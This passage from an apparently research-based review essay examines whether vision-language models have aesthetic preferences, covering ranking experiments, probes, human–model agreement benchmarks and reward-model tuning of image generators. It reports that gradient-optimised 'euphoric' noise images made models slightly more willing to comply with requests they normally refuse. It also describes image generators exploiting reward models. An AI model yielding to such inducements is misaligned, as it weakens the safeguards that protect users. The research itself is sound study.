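The student then fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking. A painting of a Mediterranean-looking bay seen from an open room ranked first. Changing the answer labels to "A" and "B", or asking the model to act as an art judge, barely changed the order. The rankings from the three prompts correlated at 0.990 to 0.996.

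These correlations are much higher than the 0.85 that Jee and Shaw found between wordings for films, but the methods differ. Reading the model's scores directly keeps small differences that a one-letter answer would hide. A picture that always leads another by 51% to 49% will rank above it every time, even though the model barely distinguishes them. The three prompts were also nearly identical, so the result doesn't show that the ranking would hold across Blumer and colleagues' 50 wordings.

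Molmo's preference was very weak in about a fifth of pairs, where it favoured one picture by less than 52.1% to 47.9%. Its choices contained many cycles, but all of them disappeared when the student ignored those pairs. One of the strongest cycles depended on a preference of just 51.6%. Random choices would still contain many cycles after a fifth of the pairs were removed, so Molmo seems to have an ordering of these landscapes.

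It is unclear what the ordering is based on. The student didn't compare it with brightness, colour or contrast, any of which could produce an equally stable ranking. Molmo could also have learned which pictures people praise by learning to connect pictures with people's words about them, even though the student chose it as a model that nobody had trained to mimic human preferences. Average human ratings of the same 64 landscapes would help test this. The student agreed with Molmo about the bay but also liked a picture that Molmo consistently ranked near the bottom. One person's disagreement is weak evidence, because people also disagree with one another about pictures.

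### How far the measures agree

If a model's choices aren't just a product of the forced-choice format, they should agree with its answers to other kinds of questions. Ren and colleagues also had models rate single experiences from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). Williams reports that these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the scores from paired choices across 42 models, and that the two agreed more closely in larger, more capable models.

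A correlation of 0.47 is moderate agreement. Both measures would put two randomly chosen experiences in the same order about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The seven-point scale probably lowers the agreement, because many experiences must share a rating. But both questions use the word "happy", so a model that simply links certain content with that word would give similar answers to both. Varying the question more widely would help to measure this effect. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) does this for other outcomes, dividing the variation in 11,528 responses between the models and the questions.

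Ren and colleagues also trained probes on twelve open-weight models. A probe is a simple formula that predicts a conversation's score from the model's internal activity after it has read the conversation. The probes' scores predicted the models' choices with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for scores fitted directly to the choices. Ren and colleagues conclude that the preferences are "not merely an artifact of output text".

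The probes show that a model's internal activity contains the information needed to predict a choice before anyone asks the question. But that activity contains a lot of information about what the model has just read, including whether the user was grateful or abusive. A probe that detected only gratitude and abuse might predict many of the choices, and the model might not use the same information when it chooses. Ren and colleagues tested the probes on conversations, so the figures don't show how well a probe would predict choices between pictures.

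A stronger test is to alter the activity that the probe measures and see whether the choices change. Williams describes an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues did this for choices between tasks. Pushing Gemma-3-27B's activity in the direction a probe had found could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. The same intervention had no effect on a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. Removing the direction left ordinary choices essentially unchanged, so the direction is at most part of what produces them.

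### Pictures made to score high

Ren and colleagues also made pictures designed to score as high as possible, which they call euphorics. Their method treats a picture the way a model receives it, as a list of numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue at each pixel. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 of these numbers.

*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walkthrough of the paper, describes how the researchers start with random noise and calculate how a tiny change to each number in the image would affect the model's preference for it. They then shift every number slightly in the direction that raises the preference, and repeat the process for 500 steps. With Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the preference score started around −2, passed the best natural picture's score at about step 75, and levelled off near +4.5.

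The finished pictures still look like noise to people, but the Center for AI Safety quotes models that described them as showing kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, and a Buddha in a lush garden with deer and butterflies. Reversing the procedure produces low-scoring pictures, in which models reported distorted faces, blood and crawling ants.

Williams notes that models compared ordinary stimuli only with others in the same medium. For the optimised pictures, however, the walkthrough describes ranking 30 pictures and 644 written descriptions together. The high-scoring pictures ranked above 97 to 100% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured".

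Ren and colleagues then tested whether models would return to these pictures. They gave a model four options that looked alike but led to different kinds of pictures: optimised high-scoring, well-liked natural, disliked natural, and optimised low-scoring. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models chose the option with the high-scoring pictures 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The promise of more such pictures also made models slightly more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse.

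These pictures might be an extreme version of something the model already prefers, much as a very sweet dessert is an extreme version of ripe fruit. Or they might be adversarial inputs, which exploit quirks in how a model processes pictures. The method used to make them comes from research on adversarial inputs, where changes to a photograph too small for people to see can make an image classifier mislabel it.

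Ren and colleagues favour the first reading because the pictures affected measures that the procedure had not optimised. Self-ratings rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and the models' open-ended writing became more positive. In *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), Richard Ren says the researchers optimised only the choice between A and B, and he takes the wider effects as a sign that wellbeing is a robust construct. According to the walkthrough, the pictures also caused no meaningful drop on standard tests of ability, so they do not simply confuse the model.

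But the wider effects would also appear if the model wrongly detected kittens in the noise. Every measure depends on the same processing of the picture, so the model would choose the noise, rate it highly and write cheerfully about it. Its preference for kittens would be ordinary, and only the detection would be wrong. This would also explain why the descriptions resemble the highest-ranked natural pictures so closely.

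A picture optimised for one model has little or no effect on another, which supports the adversarial reading. Different models could easily share a liking for kittens and gardens, so the effect must depend heavily on details of the model the picture was made for. This evidence isn't decisive, because many adversarial pictures do transfer between image classifiers. The readings are also less distinct than they seem. Ilyas and colleagues, cited in the walkthrough, argued in 2019 that classifiers often respond to patterns that people can't see but that do help to identify objects. The noise could contain patterns that usually accompany kittens in photographs.

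Optimised text gives the first reading more support. Ren and colleagues also trained a model to write descriptions that other models would strongly prefer. One readable result describes warm sunlight through leaves, children laughing, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. These are extremes of things that people like too, so a hidden pattern isn't needed to explain their appeal. However, the Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that models preferred descriptions of cosy afternoons to curing cancer. That choice makes more sense if the model is comparing how pleasant the texts are than if it is comparing how much the outcomes matter.

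The kittens and gardens in the pictures probably reflect the ordinary ranking, while the extraordinarily high scores probably come at least partly from exploiting the model's vision. Researchers could test this by making a real picture of everything a model reports seeing in the noise, including the kittens, pandas, Buddha and rainbow. If it scored far below +4.5, the content alone could not explain the noise's score. Experimenters who study agents' purchases avoid much of this exploitation by searching only for edits that leave a picture looking natural.

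The optimised pictures are weak evidence about aesthetic preference, because none of the reported descriptions suggests that the models admired the noise itself, as a person might admire an abstract painting.

### Preferring, judging and enjoying

Williams's main objection is that these experiments don't isolate what philosophers call valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a mental state. Williams accepts that researchers have found internal states in models that vary in degree and respond systematically to what a model reads, but argues that other kinds of states would pass the same tests.

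A model could prefer the kitten to *Guernica* without enjoying either. Williams points out that a person can strongly want something, get it and feel little or no pleasure, as probably happens in some addictions. The model could also be making a value judgement, ranking *Guernica* low because bombing a town is wrong. Or it could be estimating how the picture would make a person feel, which is attribution. It could also be playing a role, because the question about which experience made it happier is worded as if it can be happy, and this may prompt it to answer as a character who can.

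Some evidence from other experiments fits attribution. Williams discusses work by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as fear and joy. The same patterns appeared whether the emotion belonged to the model's assistant character, to the user or to someone in a story. As Williams says, this doesn't rule out states that are the model's own, since people probably also use some of the same mechanisms for their own emotions and other people's.

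According to Gioino, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that training could produce the role-play, because developers reward models for answers that people find helpful and emotionally appropriate. A model trained to be warm and harmless would naturally say that a family photograph made it happier than a picture of armed militants. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that it is still unclear whether a model is expressing actual feelings or representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

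These objections matter more for a claim about pleasure than for one about taste, since an aesthetic preference doesn't require any feeling. A taste that comes from role-play can still steer what a model does if the model plays the same character in nearly every conversation. But that taste should change when the model plays someone else, which an experimenter can test.

Value judgement and attribution are more serious problems. A model that ranks *Guernica* low because bombing is wrong, or because the picture would upset people, may have no preference about how the painting looks. The question about happiness doesn't distinguish these explanations from taste.

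Behaviour could be better evidence than answers. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes checking whether a supposed state predicts what a model does outside the setting that induced it. Ren and colleagues did a partial version of this check by giving models a tool that ended the conversation, which models used more often in conversations with low scores. Williams considers this the closest of the experiments to a test of valence, because unpleasant states should make a creature try to escape them. But the link was much stronger in some models than in others, and a model might end a conversation because it judges the content inappropriate.

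Williams also objects that the experiment did not test whether models would seek more of something pleasant. The repeated choice between four options comes close to such a test, since the models kept returning to the high-scoring pictures. But those pictures may appeal to the models because they exploit weaknesses in the models' vision. A more informative test would offer only two hidden supplies of natural pictures, one well liked and one disliked, without mentioning happiness. The model's choices would then show whether its ordinary ranking affects what it seeks. Even then, it might return to the lakes and kittens because it judges them more appropriate. Using equally harmless landscapes in both supplies, one ranked high and the other low, would largely rule out that explanation.

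An experimenter could also show a model abstract paintings and ask it to rank them by how much it likes them, by how good they are and by how much most people would enjoy them. People rank abstract paintings differently for themselves and for others. If the model's three rankings were nearly the same, there would be no sign of a preference separate from its judgement of quality or its prediction of what people enjoy.

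## Vision models as judges of beauty, compared with people

Developers already use vision-language models to select and grade pictures, so it matters whether the models' judgements match people's. In most experiments, researchers ask a model which picture is better or how beautiful a picture is, so these experiments test aesthetic judgement more than preference. They also need a human standard for comparison, and people often disagree about which pictures are beautiful.

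### Scores and direct comparisons

Most programs that judge pictures give each one a score. In *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether scores capture what people prefer by having eight experts both score pictures and compare them directly. The rankings implied by the experts' scores matched their direct comparisons poorly. The experts also agreed with one another much more about the best and worst pictures when they ranked them directly than when they scored them.

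Averaging scores can reverse a majority preference. Suppose one expert gives a landscape 5 and a flower painting 1, while two others give the landscape 3 and the flower painting 4. The landscape has the higher average, 3.7 against 3, although two of the three experts prefer the flower painting. The first expert has more influence on the result because they use more of the scale.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the two methods on 150 Chinese paintings in three categories. Five experts per category scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, then compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities. The experts' agreement, measured by Kendall's W, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. W is 1 when all judges give the same ranking and close to 0 when a large panel's rankings are unrelated.

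The coarse scale probably explains part of this gap. With 50 paintings and five possible scores, an expert must give at least ten paintings the same score, even if they could rank those paintings side by side. Each painting also appeared in about 24 comparisons but received only one score per quality, though comparisons still did better when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements. Differences in how harshly experts mark can't explain the gap, because W depends only on the order in which each expert puts the paintings.

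One advantage of scores is that they can show whether a painting is good. An expert who compares two poor paintings can pick the better one or call a tie, but neither answer shows that both are poor.

### Picking the best and worst of a set

Feng and colleagues tested models by having them compare pictures directly. The test has 400 tasks, each a set of pictures with similar subjects, drawn from fine art, photography and illustration. Ten experts judged each set, and their consensus determined the best and worst pictures. A model passes a task only if it identifies both correctly each time the pictures are shown, in three random orders.

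Feng and colleagues tested 20 general-purpose models and six specialised scoring models. The strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 26.5% of tasks, while human experts passed 68.9%. Newer generations of models did somewhat better than older ones, so models released since then may have narrowed the gap.

A score of 26.5% is far better than guessing. The sets contain three pictures on average, and a model that guessed afresh each time would pass only one set of three in 216. But a model with a fixed ranking unrelated to the experts' would pass one in six, or 17%, because reordering the pictures would never change its answer. A low score could therefore mean that a model chooses by position, or that it consistently likes pictures the experts don't. Feng and colleagues found that models were sensitive to order, so position explains some of the failures, but the combined score doesn't show how many.

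Models can learn expert taste from fairly few examples. After Feng and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 2,000 expert judgements, it did almost as well as one with 397 billion.

General-purpose models also do much better when asked whether a picture suits its context. The best answered up to 91.7% of such questions correctly in *AesCanvas* (2026). Models built to judge aesthetics scored below 30%, partly because they approved far too many pictures. Suitability probably depends more on what a picture means than on how good it looks, which would favour models with broad general knowledge.

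### Designers who disagree with one another

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested models on graphic design, such as posters, logos and social media posts. For each brief, four image generators each produced a design, and professional designers compared these in pairs. One group of five designers judged overall appeal, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography. Another five judged how well the designs followed the brief, including whether the requested text and colours appeared. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 briefs.

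Six open-weight vision-language models and three scoring models trained to predict how people rate pictures then judged the same pairs. They agreed with the majority of the five designers between 49.9% and 54.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. HPSv2.1, a scoring model trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, agreed most often. Most of those comparisons involved photograph-like pictures, and what the model learned seems to transfer poorly to posters and logos.

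Zhu and colleagues compare these results with a single designer's score of 74.1%. They describe this as how often a designer agrees with the majority of the other four, but their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority. Five people flipping coins would average 68.75% by that formula. One can calculate the correct figure from how often the votes split each way, counting a tie among the other four as half an agreement.

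| Designers' votes | Share of pairs | Agreement, own vote included | Agreement, own vote excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 to 2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| All pairs | 100% | 74.1% | 60.2% |

The two columns differ only when the five designers vote 3 to 2. The other four designers are then split 2 to 2 for each designer in the majority, and 3 to 1 against each designer in the minority.

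A single designer therefore agrees with the others about 60% of the time, and any two designers agree on about 58% of pairs. The automatic systems do worse than a designer by about 6 to 10 percentage points, rather than 20 or more. A small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%, so it may already agree with the panel about as often as another designer would.

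The designers agreed least about colour harmony, one of the most purely aesthetic questions, and most about whether the requested text appeared correctly, a check closer to proofreading than to taste.

The six vision-language models had severe position bias. When the experimenters swapped the two images, the models chose the same position again in 44 to 87% of pairs, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues counted those pairs as half right. Larger Qwen models showed less position bias than smaller ones but agreed with the designers no more often. The 4-billion-parameter version chose the same image in both orders in only about 23% of pairs, and its agreement with the designers on those pairs works out at roughly 63%. The 32-billion-parameter version chose the same image in 54% of pairs, and its agreement on those works out at about 57%. The smaller model probably overcame its position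 bias only when one design was clearly better.

Low agreement with people can also mean that people themselves have little taste in common. *Beauty in the Eye of AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and models chose between drawings of networks, which are dots joined by lines. Two people chose the same drawing 38.7% of the time, and a vision model matched a person's choice almost as often, 36.8% of the time.

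### Pictures with deliberate faults

Another way to deal with human disagreement is to damage a picture on purpose, so that there is a correct answer. The Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Test, which psychologists published in 1979, contains 50 pairs of abstract designs. In each pair, one design is a copy of the other with faults added, and the task is to choose the better one.

In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Have Good Taste?*, Yao and Qiu gave the test to five small open-weight models in 2025, using five wordings of the question. The models chose the undamaged design 49.5% of the time overall, and individual models scored between 45.2% and 54.2%. In the 1979 data, adults averaged about 70% and children 60%.

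Wording seemed to matter a great deal for some models. Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 65.9% when asked simply for the better design, but 38.8% when asked to describe the pictures and compare their "aesthetic appeal". Yao and Qiu found highly significant differences between models in the effect of wording. But the experiment produced 25 scores, each based on at most 50 answers. If every answer had been a coin flip, the highest and lowest scores would typically be about 64% and 36%, so the extreme scores alone are weak evidence that wording matters.

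Each model also saw each pair only once per wording, so the experiment can't separate a preference for a design from a preference for the left or right side. Because the models had about 2 to 8 billion parameters, their results are weak evidence of what larger models can do.

More capable models also have trouble locating faults. In *AUV-Bench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 12 models score web pages, and the scores agreed moderately with those of professional designers. They then showed the models two copies of a page, one of which had faults such as poor spacing or clashing colours. To pass, a model had to pick out the damaged copy, name exactly the right types of fault, and mark every affected area and no others. The best model passed in 24.7% of cases. This standard is strict, since many pages had more than one fault, but the results show that a model can score pages somewhat like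 a designer and still often fail to identify exactly what is wrong with them.

### Faces, photographs and emotions

Models match people better on faces, where human taste is also more widely shared. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of 102 faces by 2,513 people with ratings by versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. The models ranked the faces in much the same order as people did, but they gave higher scores and used a narrower range, so a 7 from a model isn't equivalent to a 7 from a person. QOVES, the company behind the experiment, sells personalised beauty advice, so it has a commercial interest in how well general-purpose chatbots rate faces.

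Grandas and colleagues interpret the match as "alignment in output". Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text, so a model may rate a face highly because similar faces appeared online beside flattering captions. In that case, its ranking would resemble people's even if it didn't see faces the way they do.

In *Assessing the Aesthetic Evaluation Capabilities of GPT-4 with Vision* (2024), Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi asked a model to predict how groups and individuals would rate pictures. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly the same questions that 511 people had answered about 347 photographs. The questions covered beauty, 32 emotions, and sensations in different parts of the body.

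The models' beauty ratings followed the human averages closely but were 1.3 to 1.4 points higher on a nine-point scale. On average, they were also closer to a person's ratings than another person's ratings were. Any good estimate of the average has this advantage, even without information about individual tastes, so the result doesn't show that the models understand people's tastes better than other people do. For example, if three people rate a photograph 3, 5 and 7, their ratings differ from one another by 2.7 points on average, while a model's rating of 5 differs from theirs by only 1.3 on average.

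Most emotions were related to beauty in the same way for people and models. Photographs that scored high on beauty also scored high on joy, admiration and satisfaction, and low on disgust and disappointment. Several other emotions differed:

| Emotion | Relation to beauty in people | Relation to beauty in models |
|---|---|---|
| Awe, entrancement | No clear relation | Strongly positive |
| Craving | No clear relation | Negative for GPT-4o, positive for Claude and Gemini |
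| Surprise, sympathy | Negative | Absent or positive |

Abe and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned about awe from writing on aesthetics, which often connects it with beauty, whereas the human participants may have associated it with fear. The method may also explain part of the difference. People chose only the three emotions they felt most strongly, so someone who felt joy, calmness, interest and a little awe had to leave one out. The models rated all 32 emotions separately, so if a model tends to rate every pleasant-sounding emotion highly for a beautiful photograph, its scores for awe and entrancement will rise along with joy.

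People and models differed even more on bodily sensations. People reported stronger sensations in the upper abdomen for photographs they found beautiful. The models' answers generally showed no such link and instead described weaker sensations in the hands and feet. The models have no bodies, so their answers can at best describe what people feel. Abe and colleagues point out that people write little about sensations inside the body, which gives a model little to learn from. Developers have also trained some models not to imply that they have a body.

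### Whether models share one taste

Models could disagree with people and still agree with one another. Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, tested this with 4,950 computer models of everyday objects, including chairs, jars and cars. They removed all colour and texture, leaving grey shapes.

They used six encoders, which are models that turn both pictures and words into lists of numbers. An encoder gives a picture of a chair and the word "chair" similar lists, so the lists can be compared. To rank objects by elegance, Bux and colleagues subtracted the numbers for "messy" from those for "elegant", which gives a direction from one word to the other:

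d = (t(elegant) − t(messy)) / ‖t(elegant) − t(messy)‖

Here t is the encoder's list of numbers for a word, and the division scales d to a length of 1. The score of object i is then:

s(i) = e(i) · d

The list e(i) is the average of the encoder's numbers for eight views of the object, also scaled to a length of 1. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Objects further towards "elegant" score higher.

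The rankings from different encoders had an average correlation of 0.36 for adjectives about style and feeling, such as "elegant" and "luxurious". This was closer to the 0.44 for geometric adjectives, such as "tall" and "angular", than to the 0.14 for pairs with no obvious connection to shape, such as "loud" and "quiet". Bux and colleagues use 0.14 as the chance level, but random directions gave a correlation of almost zero. The encoders therefore share some associations even for words with no obvious link to shape, perhaps because they learned from similar captions.

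How much the encoders agreed depended on both the adjectives and the object. They ranked jars from luxurious to cheap in fairly similar orders, with a correlation of 0.47, but the correlation for bookshelves was only 0.10. Across all the objects tested with each pair of adjectives, the correlation was 0.53 for "minimalist" and "ornate" but only 0.14 for "natural" and "artificial". Encoders agreed more when the objects differed in ways related to the adjectives. Bookshelves vary a lot in shape, but apparently not in ways the encoders connect with luxury.

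This is evidence that the encoders partly agree on what looks elegant, but it doesn't show that they share a liking for elegance, since a person can recognise an elegant chair and still prefer a messy one. Bux and colleagues collected no human ratings, so the encoders could agree with one another about elegance and all differ from people.

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Machine Taste*, had models choose the better of two K-pop songs or music videos by the same group, without giving them titles or popularity figures. Twenty-eight versions of vision-language models judged the videos with the sound removed, and six versions of audio models judged the songs. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among raters from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), ranged from 0.47 to 0.77 for videos, depending on the K-pop group, and from 0.14 to 0.43 for songs.

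These ranges aren't directly comparable, because W tends to be higher for small panels. If m judges rank items at random, W averages 1/m, which is 0.17 for six judges but only 0.04 for 28. The average correlation between pairs of judges corrects for this:

average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

By this measure, agreement runs from 0.45 to 0.76 for videos and from −0.04 to 0.31 for songs, so the difference is even larger than it first appears. Many of the 28 vision models are different sizes of the same product, which raises their agreement, but Wang and colleagues also found strong correlations between models from different developers. The models might still agree for a simple reason, such as all favouring videos with sharper pictures or more expensive sets.

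Models agree with each other much less when the pictures differ only slightly. Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, gave six models ten photographs, each in seven versions that differed only in how software had processed the light and colour. Asked which version had better overall quality, pairs of models disagreed in 19 to 65% of comparisons, depending on the pair. Grok and the open-weight model InternVL disagreed the most, and more often than the 50% expected if both had chosen at random.

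Mehmood and colleagues also found that consistent models don't necessarily agree with people. On overall quality, Claude Opus 4.6's answers varied in only 1.3% of repeated trials, the lowest rate of any model, but its ranking of the seven processing methods matched the human ranking only moderately. GPT-5.2's answers varied in 7.6% of trials, yet its ranking was closest to the human one, with a correlation of 0.86. These correlations are quite uncertain because they rest on only seven methods. There were also too few comparisons for each pair to have been shown three times in each order, so position bias could explain some of the consistency and some of the disagreement between models.

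### Agreement with people and having a preference

Poor agreement with people doesn't show that a model has no preferences. LAION-Aesthetic-V2, one of the nine systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, gives each picture a fixed score, so its choices always fit a single ranking. Yet it agreed with the designers 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. Designers also often disagreed with each other, with two designers agreeing on only about 58% of pairs. But when Zhu and colleagues checked each designer's choices among the four images for a brief, they found no circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

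Even when a model's ratings agree closely with people's, the model may only be predicting what people will say. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) describes a system that interviews a person about their taste and then predicts how they will rate pictures. It predicted the ratings better than other people did, and its errors were smaller than the changes in people's own ratings over time. The human predictors tended to guess ratings close to their own. The system can presumably predict the ratings of both someone who loves bright colours and someone who hates them, so its accuracy isn't evidence that it has a preference about bright colours itself.

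A model's choices are most informative when they are consistent but differ from people's. In the graphic design experiment, Gemma-3-27B chose the same image in both orders in about 56% of pairs, but agreed with the designers on only around 55% of those. Something other than the designers' taste was therefore guiding many of its choices, either a preference or a simple property such as brightness. If Gemma could predict the designers' choices well when asked to, but kept choosing other images when asked for its own preference, those choices would be hard to explain as failed attempts to predict the designers' choices.

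## Image generators trained on ratings of beauty

An image generator's preferences can only show in its pictures. A request for "a wedding cake" doesn't specify the number of tiers, the colour or the light. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) notes that a generator may still draw a tall, tiered, white cake every time.

A habit like this could just be how the generator depicts wedding cakes. It would look more like an aesthetic preference if the same colours, light or finish also appeared in its pictures of dogs and railway stations, and even more so if they persisted when the user asked for a different look. A default that disappears on request may only be a reasonable estimate of what most people want.

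### Default styles

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, tested whether a generator's look persists across prompts. They gave four leading open-weight generators the same prompts, based on 1,000 categories of animals and objects, and collected 4,000 pictures from each. They then trained an image classifier on pictures from 800 of the categories to identify which generator made each one. It was right every time on pictures from the other 200 categories. People who studied examples from two generators and then tried to tell the generators' pictures apart were right only 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

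A classifier can identify which generator made an image without detecting anything like taste. Using only statistics about fine texture, one classifier was right 99.8% of the time, and texture may be a by-product of how a generator builds an image, much as a camera's sensor leaves traces in a photograph. But Peng and colleagues also shrank the pictures to two pixels by two, or four patches of colour. A classifier trained on these was still right 84.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the generators must also differ in overall colour and brightness. When vision-language models described the backgrounds, FLUX.2's stood out as warm, HunyuanImage's as sunlit, and Qwen-Image's as dark and green, though the prompts had not asked for any of these qualities.

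Some evidence also suggests that default styles can persist when a prompt asks for a different one. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev often produced nearly the same photorealistic picture whether or not the prompt named an artist. However, a generator that had never learned what the artist's work looks like would do the same, so the result is better evidence of a preference if the generator could have imitated the artist.

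### From ratings to a score

Human ratings of beauty are one source of default styles. Developers can use ratings to filter a generator's training pictures, or to tune the generator after its main training. Both uses need far more ratings than people can supply, so developers first train a model to predict the ratings.

The best-documented example is the aesthetic predictor from LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, reconstructed how LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, made it. The predictor takes an encoder's numerical description of a picture and estimates how much people would like the picture on a scale from 1 to 10. It learned from three sets of rated pictures:

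| Source of the pictures | Pictures | Who rated them | Typical ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| An online photography contest, 2002–2012 | 255,530 | Contest members | 201 |
| AI-generated pictures | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| Pictures chosen to teach it about text and logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

Contest members judged each photograph against a theme, so these ratings do not all measure the same thing. Photographs for themes such as fear tended to get lower scores, and a predictor trained on those scores could learn to mark down frightening pictures, however good they are. The photographs that divided voters most tended to be unconventional, but the predictor learned only from average scores, which do not show how much voters disagreed.

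LAION ran the predictor over billions of pictures from the web. About 1.2 billion with English captions scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures filtered by these scores.

Taylor and colleagues had the predictor score 81,444 artworks from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art. Realistic cityscapes, landscapes and portraits scored highest. Of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of Paris streets, 208 scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6, but their median was 4.94, so most would pass the lowest threshold of 4.5. The threshold a developer chooses therefore strongly affects how much a filter narrows a generator's training data.

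Later reward models, such as PickScore and HPSv2 from 2023, learned from people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt. HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2, is an encoder that turns the picture and the prompt into lists of numbers and scores how closely the two lists match. Training adjusts the encoder so that the pictures people chose score higher. The score therefore reflects both how well the picture fits the prompt and how much people tend to like pictures of that kind.

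### When the score becomes the goal

To tune a generator, developers have it draw pictures, score them with the reward model and adjust the generator so that high-scoring pictures become more likely. A common form of the objective is:

maximise E[ R(x, c) ] − β · KL(G ‖ G₀)

Here c is a prompt, x is the picture the generator G produces for it, and R is the reward model's score. E is the average over many prompts and pictures. The last term is a penalty, scaled by β, that grows as G moves away from the original generator, G₀. Some methods leave the penalty out.

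This objective can turn a small majority among raters into near-uniformity. Suppose a prompt could produce either a sunny picture or an overcast one, the original generator draws each half the time, and 60% of raters prefer the sunny one. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with each score the logarithm of a picture's strength, the generator that best meets the objective draws the two in this ratio:

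sunny : overcast = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

With β at 1, the picture is sunny 60% of the time, which matches how often raters prefer the sunny picture. With β at 0.1, it is sunny 98% of the time, and with no penalty it is always sunny.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of narrowing. They tuned FLUX.1-dev to score well on HPSv2.1, using several methods, and tested it with prompts that explicitly asked for particular faces, styles, layouts and tones. These are the results for one common method, Flow-GRPO:

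| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 score | 0.310 | 0.367 |
| Range of artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.044 |
| Variation in tone | 0.408 | 0.168 |
| Variation in layout | 0.563 | 0.389 |
| Score from a separate aesthetic predictor | 6.417 | 5.888 |
| Accuracy in drawing the requested objects | 0.663 | 0.517 |

The prompts specified styles, so the narrower range means the generator followed instructions less well. In the examples that Chen and colleagues show, it drew nearly identical faces for different descriptions and failed to produce "black and white" or "low key" (mostly dark) pictures when prompted for them.

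The fall in the separate predictor's score suggests that the new style scores well with HPSv2.1 in particular. Chen and colleagues say that HPSv2.1 pushes generators towards smooth, glossy pictures and scores these higher than people would. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) mentions more extreme cases, in which researchers optimised pictures until they scored well despite having nothing to do with the prompt.

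Training on a reward model doesn't always narrow a generator this much. Chen and colleagues developed a method that corrects HPSv2.1's bias during tuning. It raised the HPSv2.1 score to 0.343 and widened the range of styles, which scored 0.253 on their test of variety. They designed both the method and the test, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Requests for ugly pictures

In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that training image generators towards one standard of beauty narrows artistic expression. To test whether the generators' default towards that standard resists instructions, they asked for its opposite. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary picture captions to include two to four qualities each that raters usually mark down. The 12 qualities included poor lighting, clashing colours, unreality and negative emotion. Artists have often used them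 on purpose, as the Dadaists did in response to the First World War.

Each of ten generators made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version. To measure conventional quality, Guo and colleagues scored both pictures against the original caption with HPSv3, a 2025 successor to HPSv2. If a generator follows the rewritten caption, the second picture should score much lower than the first.

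| Generator | Average HPSv3 score for the ugly request | Change from the ordinary picture |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 9.1 | −3.2 |
| DanceFlux (FLUX.1-dev, tuned on preferences) | 12.8 | −1.1 |
| FLUX Krea | 7.7 | −4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 6.5 | −5.2 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 10.7 | −2.8 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 2.7 | −9.4 |

DanceFlux was the least compliant. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the ugly request fit that request no better than its ordinary picture did. A vision-language model made these judgements, which agreed well with people's in a check. Tuning on PickScore also made Stable Diffusion much less responsive. But the pictures from Playground, another preference-tuned generator, changed about as much as those from the similar SDXL.

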